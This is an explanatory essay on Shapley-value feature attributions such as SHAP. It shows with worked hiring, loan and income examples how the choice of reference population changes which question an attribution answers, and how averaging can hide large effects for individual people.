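# Why feature attributions measured against a fixed population can mislead the people they describe

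## How feature attributions compare a person with a reference population

A feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model for one person. It gives each input feature, such as income, age or the number of open bank accounts, a number that is the feature's share in that output. Credit scoring, insurance underwriting and medical diagnosis now use such models, so developers, regulators and the people being scored all have reasons to want these explanations.

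Income can raise or lower a score only in comparison with another income the person might have had, so an attribution method needs a set of reference inputs. In the usual software, a developer supplies this set once, often as a sample of the model's training data, and the software uses it for every person. The resulting attribution describes how the person differs from that population. A rejected applicant may well want to know instead why the lender accepted other people in a similar position and what would have to change.

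Suppose a lender's model takes an applicant's features $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a score $f(x)$, such as the estimated probability of default. The lender rejects everyone whose score is above a threshold. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) made the additive form of attribution standard, in which a starting value and one number for each feature add up to $f(x)$. The threshold is not part of this sum, so the attribution splits up the score and not the decision. A positive number raises the score, which counts against the applicant if the score is a probability of default but in their favor if it is a hiring score.

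### The Shapley value

Many rules could split a score among features. The most widely used one comes from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed it in 1953 as a way to divide what a group of players earn together. Each player receives the average of what he or she adds on joining, taken over all the orders in which the players could join. Lundberg and Lee's family of methods, SHAP (for "Shapley additive explanations"), applies the rule to models by treating the features as players. Write $N$ for the set of all $d$ features, $S$ for a coalition (any subset of them), and $v(S)$ for the model's output when only the features in $S$ are present. The Shapley value of feature $i$ is

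$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr].$$

The bracketed term is what feature $i$ adds to the coalition $S$. The fraction in front is the probability that exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$ in a random order of joining. With two features there are two orders, so the formula is the average of what a feature adds when it comes first and what it adds when it comes second. With many features the sum becomes very long, because $d$ features form $2^d$ coalitions. Above about twenty features, software generally has to sample orders or use the model's structure.

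The Shapley value is appealing because it is provably the only rule that meets four conditions at once, as Sarpong and Commey (2026) explain in their survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*. The shares add up to the total (efficiency). Two players who add the same amount to every coalition get the same share (symmetry). A player who never adds anything gets zero (dummy). If one game is a weighted sum of two others, its shares are the same weighted sum of theirs (linearity). These conditions determine how to divide $v$ once it is defined, but they leave its definition open. This matters in practice, since Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, computed several Shapley-based attributions without approximation error and still got very different numbers for the same input.

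### Filling in absent features

The formula requires $v(S)$ for every coalition, including those missing most features, but a scoring model cannot supply these values directly. A model trained on ten features usually produces no output if one of them, such as income, is blank. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020) identifies 26 explanation methods that measure a feature's influence by removing it, and each requires a definition of removal. A few train a separate model for every subset of features, which takes a lot of computation and no longer explains the model the lender runs. Most keep the model and substitute another value for each missing one.

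For Shapley values the other values usually come from a reference distribution $D$, which SHAP's software calls the background dataset. To find $v(S)$, one keeps the person's own values for the features in $S$, takes all the remaining values from a reference input $R$, runs the model on this composite, and averages the outputs over the reference inputs:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\bigr],$$

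where $\bar S$ stands for the features outside $S$. With no features present, this is the average score of the reference population. With all of them present it is the person's own score. By efficiency, then, the attributions add up to the distance between the two, $f(x) - \mathbb{E}[f(R)]$, and each number is a piece of that distance.

For a linear model, the attribution for feature $i$ simplifies to $\phi_i = \beta_i (x_i - \mu_i)$, which is the starting point of *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020). Here $x_i$ is the person's value for the feature, $\beta_i$ is the weight the model gives it, and $\mu_i$ is its mean in the reference population. An applicant whose income equals the reference mean gets an attribution of zero for income, however heavily the model weights income.

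### A worked example: hiring movers

Merrick and Taly adapt an example small enough to work through by hand. A moving company uses a hiring model with two yes-or-no features, whether an applicant is male and whether the applicant lifts well. The model returns 1 (hire) for men who lift well and 0 for everyone else. Among the applicants, 50% are men who lift well, 40% are men who lift poorly and 10% are women, all of whom lift poorly.

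Now explain the score of 1 for a man who lifts well, with the applicant population as the reference distribution.

| Taken from the applicant | Filled in from the population | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | sex and lifting | 0.5 |
| male | lifting | 0.5 |
| good lifter | sex | 0.9 |
| male and good lifter | nothing | 1 |

The first row is the share of all applicants the model would hire. In the second row, the composite applicant is always male, and half the population lifts well, so the average stays at 0.5. In the third row, the composite always lifts well and is male nine times out of ten.

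"Male" adds 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 when it joins first and 1 − 0.9 = 0.1 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.05. "Good lifter" adds 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4 when it joins first and 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 when it joins second, so its Shapley value is 0.45. The two values add up to 0.5, the difference between this man's score and the average score.

So lifting gets nine times the credit of being male, although the model treats the two features exactly alike, since both are necessary and neither is enough alone. This is consistent with the symmetry condition, which requires equal shares only for players who add the same amount to every coalition. Here, lifting alone raises the average to 0.9, while being male alone leaves it at 0.5. The difference comes from the population, in which nine applicants in ten are men, so being a man hardly sets this applicant apart. His attribution of 0.05 for being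 male correctly describes how he differs from the other applicants, but anyone who read it as a measure of how much the model relies on sex would be badly mistaken, because this model never hires a woman.

The imbalance disappears with a different reference, even though the model and the applicant stay the same. Suppose the only reference input is a woman who lifts poorly. The average scores for the four rows become 0, 0, 0 and 1. Each feature adds nothing when it comes first and 1 when it comes second, so each gets 0.5. The figures of 0.05 and 0.45 are averages of such single-reference attributions over everyone in the population.

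### Interventional and conditional Shapley values

The procedure so far draws absent features without regard to the values of the present ones. The results are called interventional (or marginal) Shapley values, because the procedure sets some of the model's inputs by hand and cuts their link with the rest. Conditional (or observational) Shapley values keep the link by defining $v(S)$ as $\mathbb{E}[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S]$, the average score among members of the population who share the person's values on the features in $S$. In the mover example, every good lifter is a man, so the value of "good lifter" alone rises from 0.9 to 1, and the attributions shift to about 0.028 for "male" and 0.472 for lifting. The difference is starker for a second model of Merrick and Taly's, which hires all men and ignores lifting. Interventional values give 0.10 to "male" and nothing to lifting, while conditional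 values give 0.05 to each, because good lifting is evidence that an applicant is male. Conditional values do compare a rejected applicant with people who share some of the applicant's own values, but they measure correlations in the data, that is, how far knowing a feature shifts the expected score, whether or not the model uses that feature.

Chen and colleagues show the same effect in health data. They trained a linear model to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size, but not body mass index. Body mass index still received credit under the conditional version. They consider this useful when the subject of study is nature and the model is only a tool, for instance in a search for genes that affect the response to a drug. For a bank's applicants they prefer the interventional version, because the thing to explain is the bank's own model. This argument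 from the purpose of the explanation is stronger than their supporting experiment, which favours the interventional version by construction. They trained a logistic regression on loans from LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender, ranked each applicant's features by each kind of Shapley value, and then set as many as ten of them to the population mean, one after another. The predicted log odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking, but for such a model the interventional value is itself the change in log odds from setting a feature to its mean.

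Interventional values also have a drawback, because their composites can be people who do not exist. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) and much of the literature call such inputs "off-manifold". The third row of the table above depends on one. Its average is 0.9 rather than 1 only because, one time in ten, the calculation combines good lifting with being a woman, and the population contains no woman who lifts well. That combination accounts for all of the 0.05 attributed to "male". Here the invented applicant is informative, since including her reveals a rule against hiring women that the data alone could not. But when features are strongly correlated and the model is complex, the output for an impossible input may be close to arbitrary.

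Both versions are called SHAP because Lundberg and Lee defined their values with conditional expectations but assumed independent features to compute them, and the two versions coincide under that assumption. In SHAP's software for tree models, the choice can depend on an optional argument. According to the SHAP documentation, a user who supplies a background dataset gets the interventional version by default, and one who supplies none gets a version that relies on counts of training examples stored in the trees. Researchers have not settled on one version. Gnasso (2026) develops the conditional version in *Semiparametric Inference for Conditional Shapley Feature Importance* but grants that the two measure different quantities and that neither is better in general. From here on, "Shapley value" without a qualifier means the interventional version.

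### Fixed reference distributions in common use

A reference distribution is fixed, or "input-invariant", if it is chosen in advance and stays the same for every person. The simplest choice is the entire training set. The SHAP documentation suggests this only for small problems, because each coalition needs a model run for every reference input and computing time therefore grows with the size of the set.

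Most users therefore work with a random sample. SHAP's "Independent" masker, which handles ordinary tables, cuts any larger dataset down to 100 rows unless the user asks for more, so a developer who passes in 50,000 past applicants may compare each new one with only 100 of them. For tree models, SHAP's documentation recommends 100 to 1,000 random rows. Users of a similar R package typically supply 50 to 500, according to R Documentation's *kernelshap* page. Samples of this size can be too small. Merrick and Taly explained one prediction of a model for hourly bicycle rentals against 100 random references, and the 95% confidence interval for the contribution of the hour of day ran from −36 to 15 rentals. With the full test set, the interval narrowed to between 0 and 5.1.

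Clustering is another way to shorten the list. An algorithm such as k-means groups similar rows, and the centres of the groups replace the individual rows. In the example in InterpretML's *Shapley Additive Explanations*, a background of 455 rows triggers a warning about slow running times and a suggestion to sample or cluster.

A developer can go further and use a single input, often the mean of every feature. This is Lundberg and Lee's last simplification, and it is valid if the features are independent and the model is linear. Otherwise, the mean can be an unrealistic person to compare with. The average applicant at the moving company is nine-tenths male and half a good lifter, and the hiring rule has no output for such a person. An input of all zeros, common in work on images, is even less realistic in lending, where it might describe an applicant aged zero.

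Two other choices use artificial populations. One draws each absent feature separately from its own distribution, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features. The other uses the uniform distribution, which gives every possible value the same weight, however rare it is. The results for the man who lifts well are as follows.

| Reference | Average score | "Male" | "Good lifter" |
|---|---|---|---|
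| Applicant population | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Each feature drawn separately | 0.45 | 0.075 | 0.475 |
| Uniform over the four combinations | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| One woman who lifts poorly | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

The uniform distribution restores the symmetry here, but it does badly on real data. Merrick and Taly applied it to a model that predicts whether an adult earns more than $50,000 a year, and explained a low score for a well-educated person with no capital gains. Over 90% of the people in the dataset also have none. A uniform draw over the possible amounts is almost never zero, so nearly every reference input had capital gains, often large ones. As a result, capital gains received an attribution of −0.79, compared with −0.03 when the reference was the actual population.

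## How the reference population decides which question is answered

In the mover example, replacing the applicant population with one woman who lifts poorly raised the attribution for being male from 0.05 to 0.5. It changed because an attribution against a population is the average of the attributions from comparing the person with each member. Whoever picks the population therefore picks which comparisons go into the average and how much each counts.

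### An average of one-to-one comparisons

Merrick and Taly prove the rule in a few lines. For a single reference input $r$, let

$$v_r(S) = f(x_S, r_{\bar S})$$

be the score of the composite of the person and $r$. The Shapley values of this game, $\phi_i(r)$, are the single-reference attributions. For a whole reference distribution $D$, the earlier definition of $v(S)$ becomes

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[f(x_S, R_{\bar S})\bigr] = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[v_R(S)\bigr].$$

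The game against the population is thus a weighted sum of single-reference games, and the weight of each is the probability of its reference under $D$. By the linearity condition, its Shapley values are the same weighted sum:

$$\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{R \sim D}\bigl[\phi_i(R)\bigr].$$

Comparing the man who lifts well with each group of applicants gives a quick check on his attributions. Against the 50% who are also men who lift well, both attributions are 0. Against the 40% who are men and lift poorly, lifting gets 1 and being male gets 0. Against the 10% who are women and lift poorly, each feature gets 0.5. Averaged over all applicants, being male gets 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and lifting gets 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.45, the same figures as before.

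Efficiency holds in each of these comparisons, so the attributions against $r$ add up to $f(x) - f(r)$. Averaged over the references, they add up to the person's score minus the mean reference score. Two populations with the same mean score therefore produce attributions with the same sum, but the split among the features can be quite different.

Merrick and Taly show that a feature the model ignores gets zero attribution against every reference distribution. But a feature the model uses also gets zero in any comparison with someone who has the same value for it, because swapping in an identical value changes nothing. A zero can therefore mean that the model never uses the feature, or only that the person and the reference have the same value for it.

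### One applicant, three populations

In a linear model, changing feature $i$ from a reference's value $r_i$ to the person's value $x_i$ changes the score by $\beta_i(x_i - r_i)$, whatever order the features are changed in. Averaging this over the references gives the earlier formula, $\beta_i(x_i - \mu_i)$.

Suppose a lender computes a credit score as 300, plus 10 for each year of account age, minus 2 for each percentage point of credit utilisation (the share of the credit limit in use), plus 1 for each $1,000 of income. It accepts anyone who scores at least 330. An applicant has a six-year-old account, uses 60% of the limit and earns $50,000. The applicant's score is 300 + 60 − 120 + 50 = 290, so the lender rejects the application.

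The table gives the applicant's attributions against three populations. A positive number counts for the applicant.

| Reference population | Mean age, utilisation, income | Mean score | Account age | Utilisation | Income | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 5, 50, 55 | 305 | +10 | −20 | −5 | −15 |
| All accepted applicants | 12, 30, 70 | 430 | −60 | −60 | −20 | −140 |
| Similar accepted applicants | 6, 35, 45 | 335 | 0 | −50 | +5 | −45 |

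The applicant's file and the lender's formula are the same in all three rows, but the attributions change. Account age is the applicant's only strength in the first row, ties for the greatest weakness in the second and contributes nothing in the third. Income is a small disadvantage in the first row, a larger one in the second and a small advantage in the third.

All three rows are correct, but not all of them help explain the rejection. The mean score of all applicants is 305, and the lender would also reject an applicant with exactly average features. The first row therefore explains only why this applicant scored 15 points lower than someone who would also have been rejected. The second row breaks down a gap of 140 points, although the applicant missed the threshold by only 40, because the typical accepted applicant exceeds it by 100. The third row compares the applicant with people who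 were only just accepted, and nearly all of the difference comes from utilisation.

In a linear model, moving from one fixed population to another shifts a feature's attribution by the same amount for everyone. Here the attribution for account age drops by 70 points for every applicant, so ranking applicants by that attribution gives the same result with either population. But the order of the features within one applicant's explanation can change completely, and that order is what the applicant sees.

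Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2022), in *Explaining a series of models by propagating Shapley values*, found the same thing in health data. They trained a neural network on NHANES I, a US health survey, to predict death within 15 years, and explained its output for a 74-year-old man. When they compared him with a random draw from the whole sample, age and sex contributed most to the prediction, because the sample contains many women and many younger people. When they compared him only with older men, sex no longer contributed, age contributed less, and physical activity became much more important. They suggest that exercise does more for active life expectancy in old age. If so, the network had already learned that pattern, and the comparison with younger people obscured it. They add that an epidemiologist would be unlikely to compare a 74-year-old man with the general population.

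### The argument against fixed populations

In *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, Albini, Long and colleagues (2022) consider what this dependence means for people who receive bad decisions. They argue that because Shapley values explain an output in contrast to the reference inputs, a developer should choose those inputs to suit the question. The common choices are the whole training set, the people in it with the opposite recorded outcome, and the people for whom the model predicts the opposite outcome. Each of these populations is fixed, so the same one is used even for rejected applicants who are nothing like the people in it.

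They argue that a rejected applicant typically wants to know which features led to the rejection, in order to reverse it. The applicant's question is then "Why was a user rejected when compared to similar users that were accepted?" Comparing the applicant with a fixed population answers a "more generic question", namely which features contribute most to the difference between this applicant's outcome and other people's, however different those people may be from the applicant.

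They illustrate the point with a model that has only two features, A and B, so that a flat map can show where it accepts and rejects applicants. They plot one rejected applicant on the map and compute that applicant's attributions against four reference sets. In their convention, a positive attribution pushes towards rejection. Against the training set, feature A has a negative attribution, so the applicant's value of A looks "protective". This is true in the sense that a typical value of A would have made the score worse. But the applicant can't learn from it what led to the rejection or what to change, and would have to know which values of A are typical to use it at all.

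Restricting the reference to people with the opposite outcome, recorded or predicted, may help the applicant see what counted against the application, but Albini and colleagues object that such people have either far better scores than the applicant or similar scores but very different features. Their fourth reference set consists of counterfactuals, which are inputs near the applicant's own that the model accepts. Their method, Counterfactual SHAP (CF-SHAP), builds such a set for each person. With this set, both features count against the applicant. A, which had looked protective, becomes the main reason for the rejection because the score changes faster along A than along B in that part of the map.

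A figure constructed to show the reversal proves that it can happen, but doesn't measure how often it happens on real loans. The argument also doesn't separate the effect of using a fixed population from the effect of differences among applicants. If all of a lender's applicants had similar finances, one well-chosen set of accepted people would suit them all. A fixed population causes trouble when applicants differ widely, because no single set can then be close to everyone.

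Comparing an applicant with similar people can also mislead. In the loan example, the similar accepted applicants have six-year-old accounts on average, the same as the applicant's, so account age gets an attribution of zero. Yet the formula gives 10 points for each year, and with four more years on the account the applicant would have scored 330 and got the loan. The zero means only that account age does not distinguish this applicant from the similar people the lender accepted. Reading it as proof that account age had no bearing on the decision is the same kind of mistake as concluding that feature A is protective.

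### What "misleading" means here

Albini and colleagues say that explanations measured against fixed populations are "sometimes misleading". The attributions are correct for the comparison that produced them, but they mislead when the reader takes them as the answer to a different question.

The +10 for account age means that this applicant's account is a year older than the average applicant's, and that the difference was worth 10 points. Account age may still have held the applicant back, because the typical accepted applicant gained 60 points more from it than this one did. A reader who sees only "account age: +10" cannot tell whether the comparison is with the average applicant or the typical accepted one.

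This problem can arise even when the calculation is exact, the model is simple and every reference input is a real person, as may well be the case at the lender in the example. It is therefore separate from the unreliable estimates that come from a sample of 100 references and the arbitrary outputs a model may give for impossible composites, both of which make the number itself doubtful.

Naming the population next to the number would remove only part of the problem, because the applicant would also need to know what that population is like. Albini and colleagues think people can picture a group of customers similar to themselves more easily than a whole training set. In their example, someone with a new account and no mortgage learns more from a comparison with others in that position than from one with average customers, many of whom own homes and have held accounts for years.

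### What people compare with when they ask why

The claim that a rejected person has similar, accepted people in mind draws on an older literature about explanation. In Lipton's *Making a Difference*, a peasant blames a famine in India on drought, while a member of the World Health Organization blames the government for failing to store enough food. They are answering different questions, so they do not disagree. The drought explains why India had a famine that year and not in other years, while the lack of reserves explains why India had one and other countries did not. Questions that ask why one thing happened rather than another are called contrastive, and the alternative is called the foil.

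On Lipton's view, a good answer cites a cause that is present in one case and has no counterpart in the other. Suppose Smith develops paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and Jones does not. Smith's syphilis explains this difference only if Jones never had syphilis, though it is a cause of Smith's paresis either way. Similarly, a single-reference attribution gives zero to any feature for which the two people have the same value, however much the model depends on that feature.

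Psychologists reached similar conclusions. Hilton (1991), in *A Conversational Model of Causal Explanation*, argues that every why-question contains an implicit "rather than." Hilton was elaborating on the philosopher Germund Hesslow, who held that an explanation accounts for a difference between one object and a "reference class" of others. That class is very nearly a reference distribution. In *Norm Theory*, Kahneman and Miller (1986) proposed that people construct the standard of comparison on the spot, by recalling similar experiences or imagining how things might have gone otherwise. If they are right, a developer who uses one background dataset for everybody chooses the comparison quite differently from the way people do when an outcome surprises them.

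The computer scientist Tim Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, brought this work to the attention of people who build explanation software. After surveying more than 250 publications, Miller concluded that people ask why one thing happened instead of another, even when they leave the other thing unsaid. The review also passes on a useful classification by the philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber, which fits the rejected applicant well:

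- Why did the lender reject me rather than accept me?
- Why did it reject me when it accepted someone else?
- Why did it reject me now when it accepted me last year?

The natural reference for the question about last year is a single input, the applicant's own file from that time. A set of other people fits the question about someone else. Other people are less obviously relevant to the question about the applicant alone, but Lipton gives a reason to include them. When we ask why Smith and not Jones fell ill, we are often asking about Smith, and want to know what would have been different if Smith had stayed healthy. That question is too vague by itself, because Smith might have stayed healthy in endless ways. Comparing Smith with Jones narrows it, since we hold fixed what the two have in common and look only at their differences.

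Comparing a rejected applicant with an accepted one explains the rejection only if the two have a good deal in common. In a passage that Miller quotes, Lipton requires the foil to have a largely similar history, because otherwise "we do not know where to begin to answer the question". The typical accepted applicant in the loan example has held an account for twice as long as the rejected one, uses half as much of the credit limit and earns 40% more. The similar accepted applicants have held their accounts for as long as the rejected one and earn slightly less, so they come much closer to showing how this applicant might have been accepted.

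Lipton uses the example of a smoking car to show that the usefulness of an explanation also depends on the comparison. A complete list of the smoke's causes would include many things the car needs to run, and removing one of them might only stop the engine. An owner who wants to repair the car should ask why it is smoking rather than running normally. Merrick and Taly draw on the same literature when they urge the person who wants the explanation to choose the references deliberately. If grading software gives an essay a B+, they suggest comparing it with the essays that got an A−, the next grade up, instead of with all the essays.

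Van Bouwel and Weber criticize the theory because they think some why-questions have no foil, for instance when a person is simply curious how something came about. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2018) reports that the philosopher David-Hillel Ruben argued that traditional theories of explanation can handle contrasts well, which would make the new theories unnecessary. This dispute matters little for Shapley values, which need a reference whether or not every explanation needs a foil.

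The literature supports the form of Albini and colleagues' question, since it shows that people ask for contrasts and that similar cases make good ones. But it does not show which accepted people a rejected borrower has in mind, or that borrowers never want to know how they compare with everyone. Some of it also supports population comparisons. Miller reports a theory by Denis Hilton and Ben Slugoski that people pick out abnormal conditions as causes. They blame the loss of the Challenger space shuttle on faulty seals rather than on the oxygen in the air, because there is oxygen at every launch. By that standard, an attribution of 0.05 for being male is sensible at a company where nine applicants in ten are men, provided the question is what sets this man apart from the other applicants.

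Naming acceptance as the foil does little to settle whom to compare the applicant with. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) distinguishes contrastive explanations, which clarify the difference between two outcomes, from counterfactual ones, which explore how small changes to the input could lead to another outcome. It notes that this distinction blurs when only two outcomes are possible. The second and third rows of the loan table both contrast rejection with acceptance, yet they differ by 60 points on account age.

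### How far Shapley values are contrastive explanations

Even with the right reference population, Shapley values may not express the contrast well. In *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) considered several ways of reading these values as contrastive statements and found difficulties with each.

On the simplest reading, the whole set of attributions is one answer to the question "Why $f(x)$ rather than $\mathbb{E}[f(X)]$?" People ask why when something differs from what they expected, but Kumar and colleagues point out that there may be no case with the average outcome, so nobody who understands the situation would expect it. The hiring model, for example, has an average score of 0.5 but only ever returns 0 or 1.

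Merrick and Taly's version does better here because it answers the question "Why $f(x)$ rather than $f(r)$?" for references that can all be real people. Kumar and colleagues argue that someone still has to specify the reference distribution, and that the composites may still be unlike anything in the training data. A reference group that resembles the person may reduce the second problem. Chen, Lundberg and Lee expect comparisons within a reasonable subpopulation to produce fewer unrealistic composites, since mixing the values of two similar people is less likely to create an impossible combination.

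Kumar and colleagues also give a mathematical example of attributions that are almost uninformative. The model multiplies its features together, and the features are independent with a mean of zero. If any feature is absent, the average output is zero, so only the last feature added changes it. Each of the $d$ features therefore gets $f(x)/d$, even if one value is far larger than the others. With two features and the input (10, 1), both get 5. Kumar and colleagues present this as a limitation of the Shapley value for models that are not sums of separate effects, but the result also depends on the reference population. Against the single reference (1, 1), the first feature gets 9 and the second gets 0, as one would expect, since the input differs from the reference only in the first.

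Kumar and colleagues object most deeply to the averaging in the Shapley value. Each time a feature joins a coalition, there is a contrast between the output with the feature and the output without it. The Shapley value averages these contrasts over all the orders in which features can join, whereas people, according to Miller's review, treat some contrasts as more informative than others. Kumar and colleagues take an example of Lipton's from the review, in which a species of beetle grows longer wings at certain temperatures if it carries either of two mutations. Asked why one beetle has long wings and another does not, people should prefer to cite the temperature, because it is necessary and neither mutation is, but the Shapley value has to divide the credit among all three.

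The credit each cause gets depends on which beetles are compared. Suppose the reference beetle has neither mutation and lives at the wrong temperature. If the long-winged beetle carries both mutations, temperature gets 2/3 and each mutation gets 1/6, so the ranking at least agrees with Lipton. If it carries only one, temperature and that mutation get 1/2 each, so temperature, the necessary cause, no longer ranks higher. If the reference beetle instead carries the same single mutation and differs only in temperature, temperature gets all the credit.

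## What averages over a population hide about one person

Two easily confused kinds of averaging can make an important feature look minor. An attribution against a population compares one person with many reference people and averages the results into a single number for each feature. Global importance averages over the people being explained to describe how a model behaves across a whole population.

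### When comparisons cancel

In the loan example, each $1,000 of income is worth one point. Suppose half the references earn $20,000 and the other half earn $80,000. An applicant who earns $50,000 gets +30 for income against the lower earners and −30 against the higher earners, so the attribution, their average, is 0. It would also be 0 if every reference earned $50,000. The attribution is therefore the same whether income makes no difference in any comparison or a difference of 30 points in every one.

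Merrick and Taly found this cancellation in their bicycle-rental model, an ensemble of decision trees with five features. It predicted 210 rentals for 9 p.m. on 8 May 2012, compared with an average of 151 for the reference population. In over 60% of the single-reference comparisons, hour of day had the largest attribution of the five features, ignoring signs. But its overall attribution was only 3 rentals, compared with 47 for temperature, so a reader would conclude that the hour hardly mattered.

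To summarize the comparisons better, they used k-means to group the references, putting together those that produced similar attributions.

| Share of references | Average prediction | Hour of day | Temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27.6% | 28 | +140 | +32 |
| 32.5% | 131 | +31 | +38 |
| 16.5% | 128 | −57 | +107 |
| 12.9% | 309 | −86 | +14 |
| 10.5% | 375 | −247 | +58 |
| All | 151 | +3 | +47 |

The hour added 140 rentals to the prediction when compared with the quietest references, presumably from the middle of the night, and subtracted 247 when compared with the busiest. Temperature raised the prediction against all five groups, so its average at least gets the direction right. A larger sample of references would make the hour's average of 3 more precise, but the spread would remain because it comes from real differences among the references.

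The example is well suited to showing cancellation because Merrick and Taly drew ten predictions at random and picked one near the middle of the model's range, and 9 p.m. is busier than some hours and quieter than others. Cancellation can also occur for a rejected applicant, who has a poor score overall but may still be in the middle of the population on a particular feature. Merrick and Taly's loan model, which predicts default, gave a high-income borrower a score of 0.28, high enough for rejection. The borrower's debt-to-income ratio had an average attribution of 0.00. It raised the predicted risk by 0.04 against one group, with 24% of the references, and lowered it by 0.05 and 0.06 against two others, with 29% between them. These effects are not zero, though they are small beside that of recently opened accounts, which added between 0.08 and 0.14 against every group.

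### Large effects against few references

An average can also hide a feature whose effect never changes sign, if the effect is large against only a few references. One example is the well-educated person with no capital gains whose low score Merrick and Taly explained. Their income model gave this person a score of about 0.06, compared with a population average of 0.24. The table leaves out age, which made little difference. "Relationship" is the person's role in the household.

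| Share of references | Average score | Capital gains | Education | Marital status | Relationship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 55.3% | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 | −0.01 | +0.01 |
| 28.0% | 0.31 | 0.00 | +0.08 | −0.21 | −0.09 |
| 10.2% | 0.67 | −0.01 | −0.15 | −0.28 | −0.15 |
| 4.4% | 0.99 | −0.70 | −0.06 | −0.12 | −0.04 |
| 2.1% | 0.67 | +0.01 | −0.47 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| All | 0.24 | −0.03 | −0.01 | −0.10 | −0.04 |

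The 4.4% of references with the highest scores have high capital gains, and compared with them, having no capital gains lowers this person's score by 0.70. Since 0.044 × 0.70 is about 0.03, this small group accounts for almost all of the average of −0.03. Education's effects mostly cancel in the average. Education counts in this person's favor in comparisons with 28% of the references and against this person in comparisons with another 17%. The −0.47 in the fifth row presumably comes from comparisons with people who have even more education.

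More than half the references are in the first row, so they carry more weight in the average than all the others combined. Their scores are as low as this person's, so comparing this person with them explains almost nothing, and Merrick and Taly call them irrelevant. Someone who wants to know why the model did not predict a high income would learn more from the two groups with an average score of 0.67. Marital status, relationship and education account for most of the gap between this person's score and theirs.

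Merrick and Taly recommend checking the spread of the single-reference attributions, with a plot or a statistic such as the interquartile range, before relying on their average. If the spread is wide, a developer can report the attributions in groups, as in the tables. Using one group gives the ordinary attribution, and using as many groups as references gives a list of every comparison. Merrick and Taly chose five groups arbitrarily, as a compromise between brevity and precision.

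Grouping reveals the hidden patterns, but it gives the reader five explanations instead of one, and someone still has to decide which of them answers the question. The algorithm can't decide this, because it groups references by their attributions, not by whether the person would find the comparison relevant. Three cases, two of them chosen because the outcome was surprising, also don't show how often an average misleads.

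Listing every comparison would still not reveal all cancellation, because the Shapley value itself averages over the orders in which features join. For example, a fraud filter might block a payment if the card and the delivery address are from different countries. When a payment with a French card and address is compared to one with an American card and address, the first feature to join creates a mismatch and adds 1, and the second removes it and subtracts 1. Averaged over both orders, each feature gets 0, although changing either one alone would block the payment.

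Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026), in *Null importance*, note that a Shapley value of zero does not prove that a feature never contributes. Discussing a causal version of the method, they add that they know of no work showing that contributions often cancel out in practice.

### Averaging over people

Global importance summarizes a feature's influence on a model across a whole population. A common measure takes the attributions of many people, drops the signs and averages the sizes:

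$$\bar\phi_i = \mathbb{E}_{X}\bigl[\,|\phi_i(X)|\,\bigr],$$

where $\phi_i(X)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ for person $X$. The signs have to go because swapping the person and the reference reverses the sign of a single-reference attribution. If the people and the references come from the same population, the signed attributions always average to zero.

Suppose the lender in the loan example adds a bankruptcy flag to its formula. The flag costs 200 points, and 2% of applicants have one. By the formula for linear models, a flagged applicant's attribution is −200 × (1 − 0.02) = −196, and everyone else's is −200 × (0 − 0.02) = +4. The global importance of the flag is then

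$$0.02 \times 196 + 0.98 \times 4 = 7.84.$$

A feature that typically moves scores up or down by 30 points has a global importance of about 30, nearly four times that of the flag. The flag would barely be visible in a chart of global importance, yet it determines the outcome for most of the people it could plausibly affect. An applicant who would otherwise score 430, the average for accepted applicants, drops to 230 with the flag, below the threshold of 330.

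The flag ranks low because it is rare. If a share $p$ of applicants had it, its global importance would be $200 \times 2p(1-p)$, which reaches 30 only when just over 8% of applicants have the flag.

SHAP's software has the same preference by default. Its *beeswarm plot* draws one dot per person for each feature, and according to the documentation, the default order puts more emphasis on "broad average impact" than on rare but large effects. A developer looking for features that matter greatly to individual people can sort by the largest absolute value instead, which would give the bankruptcy flag in the loan example a value of 196.

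*Explainable AI for Trees* (2019) reports this pattern in a model that predicts mortality from 79 features of 14,407 participants in NHANES I. Many medical test results have little global importance, but the plot of individual attributions has long tails because an abnormal result sharply raised the predicted risk for a few people. The rare large effects all raised the predicted risk. The paper's interpretation is that there are many ways to die unusually early from out-of-range measurements, but few ways to live unusually long.

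### Why a fixed population does not make an attribution global

An attribution measured against a fixed population still explains one person's score. The flagged applicant's explanation would show −196 for bankruptcy, probably at the top, even though the lender used the same reference population for everyone. The global importance of bankruptcy would be 7.84 for every applicant.

The difference is less obvious in a linear model, where everyone with the same value for a feature gets the same attribution for it. It is clearer when features interact. In the mortality model, the attribution for a blood pressure of 180 varied with age, because high blood pressure raised the predicted risk more for younger people.

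Sudjianto and Burakov (2026), in *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models*, describe weight of evidence, a traditional credit-scoring measure that ignores the rest of a person's record. The measure compares how common a category is among people who defaulted and people who did not. A credit utilisation of 85% gets the same weight of evidence in a fifteen-year file with no missed payments as in a two-year file with recent missed payments. They develop a conditional version that measures what the utilisation adds once the lender knows the rest of the applicant's file.

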